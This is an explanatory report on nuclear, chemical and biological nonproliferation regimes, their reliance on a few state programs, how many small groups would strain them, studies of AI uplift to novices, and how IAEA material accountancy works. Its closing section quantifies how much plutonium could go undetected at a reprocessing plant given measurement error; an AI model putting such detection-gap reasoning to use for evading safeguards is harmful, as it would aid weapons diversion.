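# Nonproliferation regimes built for a small number of state weapons programs, and how they would fare against many small groups

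## What do nonproliferation regimes assume about who builds the weapons?

Nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from spreading to new owners. No single body runs it. Since the 1950s, governments have gradually built it from treaties, inspections, export controls and cooperation between navies, customs services and spies. Diplomats call the parts that deal with one kind of weapon a regime. Nearly all the builders were trying to stop state programs, meaning weapons efforts that a government runs with a budget, staff, sites and territory. They treated small groups as an afterthought at most. Small groups are non-state organizations, cells or individuals with laboratory-scale resources and no territory through which they could be held accountable.

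### The parts of the system

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the centre of the nuclear regime, opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Of its 191 parties, five (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The others promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate toward disarmament.

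The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, uses measures called safeguards to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. According to an IAEA brochure, a core group of over 275 inspectors helps cover 190 states and more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, and inspection work totals over 14,000 days in the field.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons and has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate. Talks on a protocol to add verification collapsed in 2001.

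Alongside the treaties, exporting countries have formed supplier groups, which informally coordinate their members' export controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, and the Australia Group in response to Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s. Much of what they control is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and weapons uses. When export controls fail, governments can still try interdiction, which means stopping a weapons-related shipment in transit. The best-known arrangement for this is the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003.

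### The state premise in the texts

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, is open only to states, and the duties in its eleven articles fall on them. Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to hand weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", which covers a militia or a sect. But the same article bans help with manufacture only when it goes to a "non-nuclear-weapon State". Read literally, that clause would not stop a government from coaching a private group in bomb-making, as long as it handed over no weapon. In 2004 the UN Security Council covered part of this gap with Resolution 1540, which is separate from the treaty.

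Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all uranium, plutonium and thorium in peaceful use on their territory or under their control. Inspectors also check private companies' reactors, but as part of the state's holdings.

The working rules come from a model agreement, INFCIRC/153. The state sets up a national accounting system for its nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies the "findings of the State's system", partly by taking its own measurements. The IAEA may request only the minimum information it needs for this work. It must also obtain the state's consent to the inspectors it proposes, although its governing board can take up the matter if a state keeps refusing.

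By the IAEA's own description, most of the information it uses comes from the state, and very little comes from third parties. The agency also buys satellite images and takes dust samples, which can show traces of material that nobody reported. Inspectors look for a mismatch between what a government has declared and what they find. If a group is working without the government's knowledge, inspectors have no declaration of its work to compare with their findings.

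If inspectors find a breach, Article XII of the IAEA Statute requires them to report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-nation Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to all members and to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly. If the state does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for its materials and equipment back, and the state can lose its rights as a member. Only a government could lose these things. The model agreement also treats the state as an equal party in a dispute. The Board must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it, and certain disagreements go to a tribunal to which each side names an arbitrator.

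Under the biological convention, a party that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, according to the summary of Article VI in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. Under the chemical convention, the members' conference brings grave cases to the Council and the General Assembly. Both treaties cover private persons indirectly, by requiring each government to forbid the weapons on its own territory. That government's police and courts then deal with offenders.

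### How many programs have there been?

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-armed, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Israel has never confirmed its arsenal, but few people doubt it exists. In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) is generally pessimistic, but it calls the record on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons impressive by historical standards.

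Other states started work toward nuclear weapons and stopped. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. War and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's program, and Libya negotiated an end to its own in 2003. Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia also explored building a bomb, a few through secret military projects and others through little more than studies. That makes ten, but a list that includes every government that once asked its scientists to look into a bomb can run to more than twenty. Iran is hard to classify because the IAEA concluded that it had a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003, and Iran denies it.

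There is something close to an official count of chemical weapons programs, because the treaty requires its members to declare their stockpiles and production plants. Eight states declared stockpiles to the OPCW: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria, the United States and one that asked not to be named, which most observers take to be South Korea. Fourteen declared that they had, or once had, a production plant. Japan is one of the fourteen because of a plant that belonged to Aum Shinrikyo, the religious sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The treaty's declaration form listed plants only by country, so the sect's plant was declared under the country where it stood.

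Both chemical figures are minimums. Egypt and North Korea, which many governments suspect of having chemical weapons, never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Syria's declaration under it was incomplete.

The count of biological programs is the least certain of the three. Documents or official admissions establish programs in Germany (during the First World War), France, Japan, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa. The evidence for other programs is mostly one government's accusations against another. The United States, for example, says that Russia and North Korea have offensive programs now, and Russia denies it. States don't have to declare stockpiles to inspectors, because there are no biological weapons inspectors, and the equipment for making the weapons looks much like a vaccine maker's.

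Several countries appear on more than one list, so at most a few dozen governments had programs for any of the three kinds of weapon over a century. This count includes only known programs. If a state program was missed, the count is slightly too low. However, the count would leave out almost all small groups, because researchers compiled the lists country by country.

### Five working assumptions

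Nonproliferation regimes depend on five assumptions about the adversary, which their designers did not set out as a list. The actors are few, outsiders can name them, their work is large enough to see, they must import some of what they need, and they have something to lose.

The system is affordable because there are few actors. For each state, the IAEA identifies the plausible paths to weapon-usable material, sets objectives for the steps along them, draws up an annual plan and then reports a conclusion to its Board. Spread evenly, 14,000 field days over 1,300 locations would come to about eleven days each. This is enough because most sites are uneventful and there have never been more than a handful of difficult countries at a time. The system was not designed for thousands of suspects with no fixed location.

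Identifying who is building a weapon matters because every later step must be directed at someone. In November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it "does not know" the exact location of an Iranian enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether there is nuclear material in it, according to an Associated Press report relayed in JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. This is a serious gap, but the agency knows that the plant exists and that it is Iran's, so it can demand an answer and put a refusal on record.

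The third assumption, that weapons programs are visible, comes from the physics of nuclear weapons. Making the explosive material takes enrichment plants, or reactors and plants to process their fuel. These need buildings, power and a workforce, and they leave traces. The assumption holds less well for chemical weapons and even less well for biological ones, which is partly why the biological count is so uncertain.

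Imports give outsiders a second chance to detect a weapons program. Under Article III.2 of the NPT, no party may supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material will be under safeguards. The nuclear supplier groups turned this rule into lists of controlled goods. These controls can block a program's foreign purchases, raise their price, delay them or expose the program through an unusual order, but they don't affect a program that can make everything at home or needs only ordinary goods.

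Safeguards also assume that the adversary has something to lose. The model agreement gives them two aims, timely detection of a diversion and deterrence "by the risk of early detection", and the second works only on somebody who fears being found out. A government may fear losing trade, loans, allies, reactor fuel or its hold on power, or having its sites bombed. JNS also reports that the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, argued in November 2026 that force against Iran was no longer necessary because the economic pain was so great. Whether or not he is right, that reasoning can apply only to an actor with an economy.

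The last of these five assumptions is the most important. Inspectors and intelligence services provide information about a weapons program, but that information stops the program only if someone can then punish its owner.

### How the system stands in 2026

Iran fits this picture about as well as any country could, and the system is in trouble with Iran.

The parties to the NPT review it every five years. Their four-week conference in New York in April and May 2026 ended without an agreed closing document, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The main obstacle was a line in the draft that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Anonymous diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, that the American delegation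 insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the US and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that there was no consensus and did not submit the draft for adoption, so no country formally blocked it.

States have also quarreled over issues other than Iran. In 2015 the United States refused a proposal for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to passages about the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupies at Zaporizhzhia. Zaporizhzhia and North Korea both caused disputes again in 2026, and Chatham House thinks one of these might have blocked the document if the dispute over Iran had not. The five nuclear-weapon states also worked together to remove firm commitments on disarmament, which many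 of the other states believe they are owed as their half of the bargain.

The missing communiqué had no legal effect. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that the obligations remain, and no inspector lost a right of access. But its absence made governments less ready to act together, and the Security Council, the last step in enforcement, depends on that readiness.

The same weakness appeared in September 2026, when the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council. The Board had found Iran in non-compliance almost fifteen months earlier, on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), a Reuters dispatch, gives the vote as 23 to 3 with eight abstentions and suggests the Council is unlikely to do much, since Russia and China have vetoes. The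 agency estimated that before the June 2025 strikes Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons by the agency's yardstick if enriched further. It doesn't know how much survives because Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. Iran says it will continue to do so for as long as the United States threatens it. Here the last of the five assumptions works against the others, because punishing Iran led it to shut inspectors out.

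Iran may also leave the NPT. Under Article X, a party can withdraw by giving the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and stating its reasons. In November 2026, Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* described an intense debate in Iranian society and its circles of power. In TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*, a senior lawmaker said that withdrawal bills are ready and await only a decision by the state. Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* reported that, according to the foreign ministry's spokesman, no such decision had reached the ministry and Iran still considers itself bound by the treaty. Though serious, this is still a dispute with a known party, which would have to announce its exit in writing.

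### Three ways the premise can break

One way is for more states to start programs. If a dozen governments sought nuclear weapons at once, each would still have a capital, sites and an economy, and the texts would still apply to them, but attention would run short. The Board needed fifteen months for one referral, even with the most powerful governments pressing for it. Each new program would also give neighbours a reason to start their own.

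Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran a private network of dealers and workshops that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea until it was exposed in 2003 and 2004. The sellers had signed no treaty and belonged to no export-control group, so refusals by established exporters became much less effective. But Khan's known customers were governments, which could still be pressured. Libya gave up its weapons program when it had more to gain from trade.

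A small group may build a weapon without any state acting as supplier or builder. Such groups could be numerous and unknown until they act, and satellites cannot see work done inside a laboratory. Whether a group needs imports depends on the weapon, but a nuclear explosive still requires material that no small group can make itself. Members do risk prison, but police have to find them first, and the treaties leave that work to each national government.

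## What changes when many small groups replace a few states?

If small groups could build weapons of mass destruction, the authorities would have many more suspects to watch, and each suspect would leave fewer traces than a government does. How well the authorities could cope would depend first on what the weapon requires.

### Three cases, by what the weapon needs

Governments know what goes into a nuclear bomb, so they can list the ingredients and watch for them. They can't do this for a destructive discovery, meaning a new way to cause mass harm, because nobody can list its ingredients before someone has found out what they are.

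No one can choose whether a weapon's ingredients will be rare, either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* illustrates this with an imagined history. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, it was unclear what a bomb would require. Later work showed that it requires kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a large and costly effort can produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough.

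In case A, the weapon needs a scarce, controlled material, and the standard example is the real nuclear bomb. A small group can't make the material, so it would have to steal it, buy it or be given it. According to a 2024 US National Academies report, quoted in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026), terrorists would need a state to be complicit, its controls to fail or the state itself to fail. So even when a small group makes the bomb, the material comes from a state that others can press to guard its stocks.

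In case B, the weapon needs commercial goods or services that leave a trail. One example would be a disease agent that a group could build only with made-to-order DNA. The group doesn't need a government's involvement, but it does need a seller, who can check customers, keep records and refuse orders. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that people don't buy their own machines. This would keep such a weapon in case B.

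In case C, the weapon needs only ordinary goods and knowledge, so sellers would have no reason to be suspicious. In Bostrom's thought experiment, it can be made from a battery, metal and glass. The US government could try to ban nuclear physics, but some of the physicists who lost their jobs would guess the reason. It could also try to confiscate glass and batteries, but it would probably find the political will only after a few cities had been destroyed.

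A discovery can also move an existing weapon from one case to another. If someone found a way to make bomb material with ordinary equipment, nuclear bombs would move from case A to case C, and guarding the existing stocks of uranium and plutonium would no longer keep groups from building them.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

Suppose that inspectors, police and spies find and stop each attempt with probability p, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that they stop all n attempts is then pⁿ. A p of 0.9 would be good by existing standards. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) say the IAEA aims for about a 90% chance of detecting a state's diversion of a significant amount of nuclear material.

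| Attempts (n) | Chance of stopping all of them at p = 0.9 | Average number missed at p = 0.9 | p needed for a 90% chance of stopping all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.5 | 0.979 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 100 | 0.9999 |

A system that stops nine out of ten attempts to build a weapon has a better than even chance of stopping all of them if there are only five. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all of a thousand attempts, it could miss no more than about one in ten thousand. No inspectorate or police force comes close to that.

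The nonproliferation system has never needed to stop every state. Several governments got nuclear weapons despite efforts to prevent it, and none has used one in war since 1945. A state that gets the weapons still has something to lose, so other states can deter it from using them. A small group may use its weapon straight away, so the system has to keep such groups from getting one, because it can't count on deterring them.

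If regimes responded to many small groups by watching more people more closely, they would get many false alarms. Suppose ten of 100,000 laboratories are working on a weapon, and a screening method flags 90% of those and 1% of the innocent ones. It would raise nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. If five of 190 states were hiding a program, the same method would raise four or five true alarms and about two false ones. The method is equally accurate in both cases, but weapons programs are much rarer among the laboratories.

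Someone has to follow up each alarm, and a list of a thousand suspect laboratories would be about three-quarters as long as the IAEA's worldwide list of sites. A second, independent check of the same quality would cut the false alarms to about ten, but it would also miss another real group, leaving eight of the original ten.

The number of people the authorities must screen depends on the input case. In case A, they can watch the places that hold the material. In case B, they can watch the buyers. In case C, they would have to watch everyone with a workbench.

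### What the simple model leaves out

Real attempts aren't independent. Groups may copy the same method or use the same supplier, so one arrest may expose the rest. At the extreme, the authorities catch either everyone or no one. With 50 attempts and p at 0.9, they would have a 90% chance of stopping all 50, compared with 0.5% if the attempts were independent, and a 10% chance of missing all 50. The average number missed is five either way. Links between groups therefore make a clean record more likely, but they also make it more likely that many attempts get through at once.

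Most attempts would fail even if no one stopped them. Kempkey and colleagues calculate the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as the rate of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the severity of a success. If 5% of the attempts that escape notice succeed, then 1,000 attempts at p = 0.9 lead to about five attacks on average, not 100. With 50 attempts, the chance of no attack is 78%. Kempkey and colleagues also find that past groups were held back mostly by practical barriers, namely a lack of money, organization or the ability to carry out a plan, and that knowledge was rarely the only thing missing.

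Small groups can also be deterred, since people who expect the police to catch them may never start. Kempkey and colleagues add that groups with close ties to a local population hold back because they would lose recruits, money and legitimacy if they killed indiscriminately. That restraint would presumably be weaker in a sect or a three-person cell that depends on nobody outside it.

These corrections make the numbers less alarming but don't remove the problem. If n rises a hundredfold, the success rate has to fall a hundredfold to keep the number of attacks the same, and a technology that makes weapons easier to build would probably raise both n and the success rate.

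### Bostrom's hypothesis

Bostrom argues that for any act, however cruel or self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. He calls those who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". If 50 million people had the means to do so and one in a million of them wanted to, there would be 50 attempts.

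Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly the present one, police can't reliably stop small groups before they act, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

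How high p has to be depends on how destructive the weapon is as well as on the number of attempts. If five semi-skilled people could build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons in a year, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive, though the threat from a rich terrorist organization would grow substantially. If the same five people could make a biological agent that killed billions after a single release, he expects that civilization would probably end within a few years.

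Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question and thinks only that nobody should be confident it's false. He attaches no date to it, so no run of harmless inventions could refute it, and it gives no particular reason to expect trouble in this decade.

Bostrom argues that to deal with any such invention, civilization would need real-time surveillance of the whole world, and in some scenarios would need it before the invention arrives. False alarms are a serious objection to surveillance on this scale. A system that wrongly flagged 1% of eight billion people would produce 80 million innocent suspects, so it would need to be far more accurate than any existing screening, as well as far more intrusive. Bostrom accepts that narrower measures, such as monitoring DNA suppliers and checking the backgrounds of some laboratory staff, give partial protection, though these measures suit case B and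 would do little in case C.

### A race between hiding and finding

Technology may change p as well as n. The political scientists Allison and Herzog model this for nuclear weapons as a race between hiding and detection. One index, P, measures how well a state can hide a weapons program, and another, D, measures how well others can find it. Their Relative Advantage Index is P minus D. It starts at −30, with P at 20 and D at 50, because by their reading experts agree that detection is ahead today.

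P grows along an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then levelling off at 120, because better design tools don't remove the limits of physics and materials. It initially doubles every 36 months in the Limited AI case, where AI levels off, every 25 months in the Disruptive AI case, where AI improves steadily, and every 7 months in the Transformative AI case, where AI takes off. D rises in jumps because governments tend to improve detection after a crisis. In the ordinary case, it gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. In the "moonshot" case, a large early investment adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 and makes the detectors more discriminating.

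A formula then converts the index into a chance of detection, which never drops below 10%. That chance falls steeply, from about 98% when the finders lead by 10 points to about 12% when they trail by 10. Most of the risk therefore depends on when the hiders overtake the finders.

Allison and Herzog assume one secret attempt worldwide every 20 years. In further runs, they let the rate rise up to fourfold once the hiders are well ahead, reasoning that more governments would then be tempted. They report the average number of undetected attempts in ten years.

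| Growth of hiding ability | Ordinary detection | Moonshot detection | Ordinary detection, more states tempted | Moonshot detection, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI (36 months) | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Disruptive AI (25 months) | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI (7 months) | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

A figure of 0.17 means a 16% chance of at least one undetected attempt in the decade, and 1.44 means a 76% chance. The moonshot nearly removes the risk when hiding improves slowly but makes little difference when it improves fast. With a doubling time of 7 months, the hiders pull ahead after about 13 months, and the better detectors delay this by only about four months. In that case, the authors conclude, governments would do better to control the technology, for instance through export controls or limits on the release of AI models, and to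 reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

These inputs are assumptions or estimates. Allison and Herzog chose the starting values, the ceiling and the steepness of the curves for plausibility, and they call the index a heuristic, not a predictive tool. The attempt rate matters most. With a constant rate of one attempt in 20 years and a chance of detection that never falls below 10%, the total can't exceed 0.45 however good the hiders become. They get that rate by giving about ten technically advanced states a 0.5% chance each per year, and they check it against the secret programs that came to light after 1991. But that check leaves out any programs that stayed hidden, which are the ones the model is about.

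The model also covers only states. In the runs with a constant attempt rate, the results rise in proportion to that rate, so replacing ten states with 1,000 small groups, each with the same 0.5% chance, would raise every figure a hundredfold. Even the best result in the table, 0.003, would become 0.3, or about a one in four chance of an undetected attempt in ten years. This is only an illustration, because the detection curve describes a search for things like enrichment plants, and a weapon that a group could make in a laboratory would be harder to find.

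### Why new technologies may change little

Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, reached a much calmer conclusion in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, also published in 2025. Montgomery expects new technologies to have a small net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, as earlier ones did. The number of states able to build a bomb has kept growing, but few of them have built one.

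He divides the spread of a technology into four stages. In diffusion, new users get access to it, unless export controls, monitoring or sabotage stop them. In adoption, they make it work, which takes money, supporting industry and tacit knowledge (skill learned by practice that is hard to write down). In integration, they fit it into their existing program. In stabilization, other governments try to contain the effects, for instance through arms control, stronger norms or confidence-building measures. Users can fail at adoption or integration, and even when they succeed, other governments' countermeasures may cancel the gain.

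Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges, on balance, slowed the spread of the bomb. His main example is the Khan network, which ought to be the best case for the opposite view. The centrifuge plans that Khan stole were incomplete and inaccurate, and came from a design that the European enrichment company Urenco had already abandoned. They also left out why the designers had picked certain materials and dimensions. By one estimate Montgomery cites, Pakistan's design took six years to complete, while simpler home-grown designs took two on average. Khan's customers all needed the same parts, so intelligence services could also learn from their orders what to look for.

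He applies the same reasoning to 3D printing, which could help a country make centrifuge parts without importing them. A building full of printed centrifuges still gives off as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges, and orders for the special metal powders could be a new warning sign.

Allison and Herzog answer that AI is different because companies sell it everywhere for ordinary purposes. A government that wants a bomb will therefore already have people who know how to use AI, much as Ukraine's drone racers became the core of its military drone operations. They also expect AI to pass on tacit knowledge, which Khan's customers lacked. Montgomery says little about this possibility because his discussion of AI is mostly about using it to find weapons programs.

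By his argument, small groups would have even more trouble than Libya in making a difficult technology work, because they have no industry and few engineers. But the countermeasures in his first and last stages depend largely on suspicious orders that outsiders can notice and on governments that they can bargain with. Case A has both, case B has only the orders, and case C has neither. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of an expert's skill AI can give to a beginner.

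### How much does AI help beginners now?

In June 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI warned that its coming models might soon be capable of "novice uplift", helping people with little scientific training to make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in a laboratory that summer. It gave 153 beginners eight weeks to work through tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading AI models of the time, with their safety filters off.

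Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells, 69% against 55%, but this difference fell just short of significance. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues made a pooled estimate that people with AI succeeded about 1.4 times as often on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

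The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence about a moderate one. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst case, since models and users are both improving. But the participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so even the few who finished hadn't shown that they could run such a project alone.

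Developers' own assessments are more recent, but they aren't independent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). CB-2 is close to a destructive discovery. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July it gave Claude Opus 5 the same rating. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons.

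So the company doesn't believe its models can yet replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to design a new weapon, and a small group would start with less. Outsiders have trouble checking that judgment. When MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the same finding about a later model, Mythos 5.1, it emphasized that the finding depended heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test for novel weapons that it knew of was from May 2026.

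## How does the IAEA detect missing nuclear material?

The IAEA relies mainly on material accountancy to find out whether anyone has diverted plutonium or uranium to weapons. It checks measured stocks and flows of nuclear material against the operator's books. This is like a warehouse stock check, but some of the material is radioactive liquid in pipes behind thick concrete.

Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement, defines the aim of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons, other explosive devices or "purposes unknown". Because "purposes unknown" is included, inspectors don't have to prove that a government is building a bomb, only that material has left its declared use and the government can't account for it. Paragraph 29 makes material accountancy the measure of "fundamental importance" and treats seals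 and cameras as important additions.

The method is older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Before the IAEA existed, some countries that exported reactors and fuel sent their own inspectors to check on them, according to *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020). The agency wrote its first procedures in 1959 for one Japanese research reactor that ran on Canadian uranium. Reactors are fairly easy to check because their fuel comes in solid pieces, so inspectors can rule out diversion of the material in them by confirming that all the pieces are still there. Plants that handle nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas are much harder to check.

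### From the operator's books to the balance

The state and the IAEA divide each plant into material balance areas, which are zones where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves. The operator measures material at agreed places called key measurement points, such as the dock where deliveries arrive, the tank where a product leaves and the store where stock is kept. The operator also records each movement. The state's nuclear authority collects these records and regularly reports the changes to the IAEA.

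Inspectors then compare the state's reports with the operator's records, and the records with the material itself. According to Georgia Tech, they count and weigh items to check the records. They can estimate what is in a container from the radiation it gives off, or send a sample to a laboratory. In 2023, IAEA inspectors collected 565 samples of nuclear material and used 1,056 systems for measuring material without opening or damaging it.

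About once a year, the operator measures everything in the area, and inspectors check the result. This is the physical inventory. The operator can now draw up a balance:

**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments and waste − closing stock**

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 500 kg and sends out 480 kg. It should have 120 kg left. If the operator finds 117 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

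Even when no material has been diverted, the answer is almost never exactly zero. Scales drift, samples differ slightly from the batch they came from, and material sticks to the insides of pipes. The balance can even be negative, which would mean the plant had more material than it should. So the inspectors have to judge whether such errors could explain a difference of 3 kg. For this reason, paragraph 30 of the model agreement requires the IAEA to state the amount unaccounted for in each area, along with the limits of accuracy of that figure.

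### Seals and cameras

Remeasuring everything at every visit would take too long, so inspectors put a seal on a container after measuring it. The seal wouldn't stop a thief, but if it is intact at the next visit, the inspectors can usually rely on the old measurement. Cameras serve the same purpose where operators have to move things around. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit in Washington, gives the examples of video cameras in spent fuel stores and seals on reactor components.

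In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In 2023, equipment at 165 facilities sent data to the agency remotely.

Inspectors also check the building against the design the state submitted, because an unreported pipe could carry material past every measurement point.

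### How much, and how soon?

INFCIRC/153 doesn't define "significant quantity" or "timely". *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) traces the numbers for both to an advisory group of technical experts that considered the problem for several years and sent the IAEA its recommendations in 1977.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a first nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains the chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. The last figure is higher because a state would have to enrich the uranium further and would lose some in the process. All three figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they are larger than the amount in a finished weapon.

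Inspectors use the significant quantity to decide how many items to check. Suppose a store holds 500 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each. To take a significant quantity, a state would have to empty eight of them. To have a 90% chance of opening at least one empty can, inspectors need to check about 125 cans at random. The number to check for a 90% chance is roughly N × (1 − 0.1^(1/d)), where N is the number of cans and d is the number the state would have to empty.

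The timeliness goals set how often inspectors should check nuclear material. They depend partly on how long the IAEA thinks a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | IAEA estimate of time to make metal parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
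| The same materials in unused fuel or other compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The estimates are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state has already built its secret workshops, practiced with substitute materials, and made and tested the rest of the bomb. The IAEA can allow more time for detecting missing material in states where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear work. It reached that conclusion for 75 states in 2024, all of which had an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

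Inspectors need access to meet these goals. The IAEA (2026) considers its check on Iran's highly enriched uranium overdue under the one-month standard, and in November it said it couldn't rule out a diversion in Iran, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

### A reprocessing plant's annual error

A reprocessing plant chemically separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Nuclear material is hardest to account for at this kind of plant, because the plutonium formed inside a reactor and nobody weighed it before it arrived. The operator gets a first good measurement only after dissolving the fuel, by estimating the volume of liquid in a tank and analyzing a sample.

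Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Spent fuel from ordinary power reactors is about 1% plutonium, so a plant of that size would process about 8,000 kg of plutonium annually. Cochran puts the usual discrepancy in a reprocessing plant's books at 0.5% to 1% of what passes through, which makes the annual balance uncertain by about 40 to 80 kg, or five to ten significant quantities.

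The amount that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kg, so that an honest plant's balance falls within 80 kg of zero in about two years out of three. If inspectors raised the alarm at 80 kg, they would accuse an honest operator about one year in six. To cut this to one year in twenty, they would have to set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg.

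But a state that took exactly 132 kg would have an even chance of escaping detection, because measurement error is as likely to hide some of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 90% chance of detection, the missing amount has to be 1.28 standard deviations above the alarm threshold, or 2.93 standard deviations in all. That is 234 kg, or about 29 significant quantities. With the better measurements, at 0.5%, it is still 117 kg, or about 15 significant quantities.

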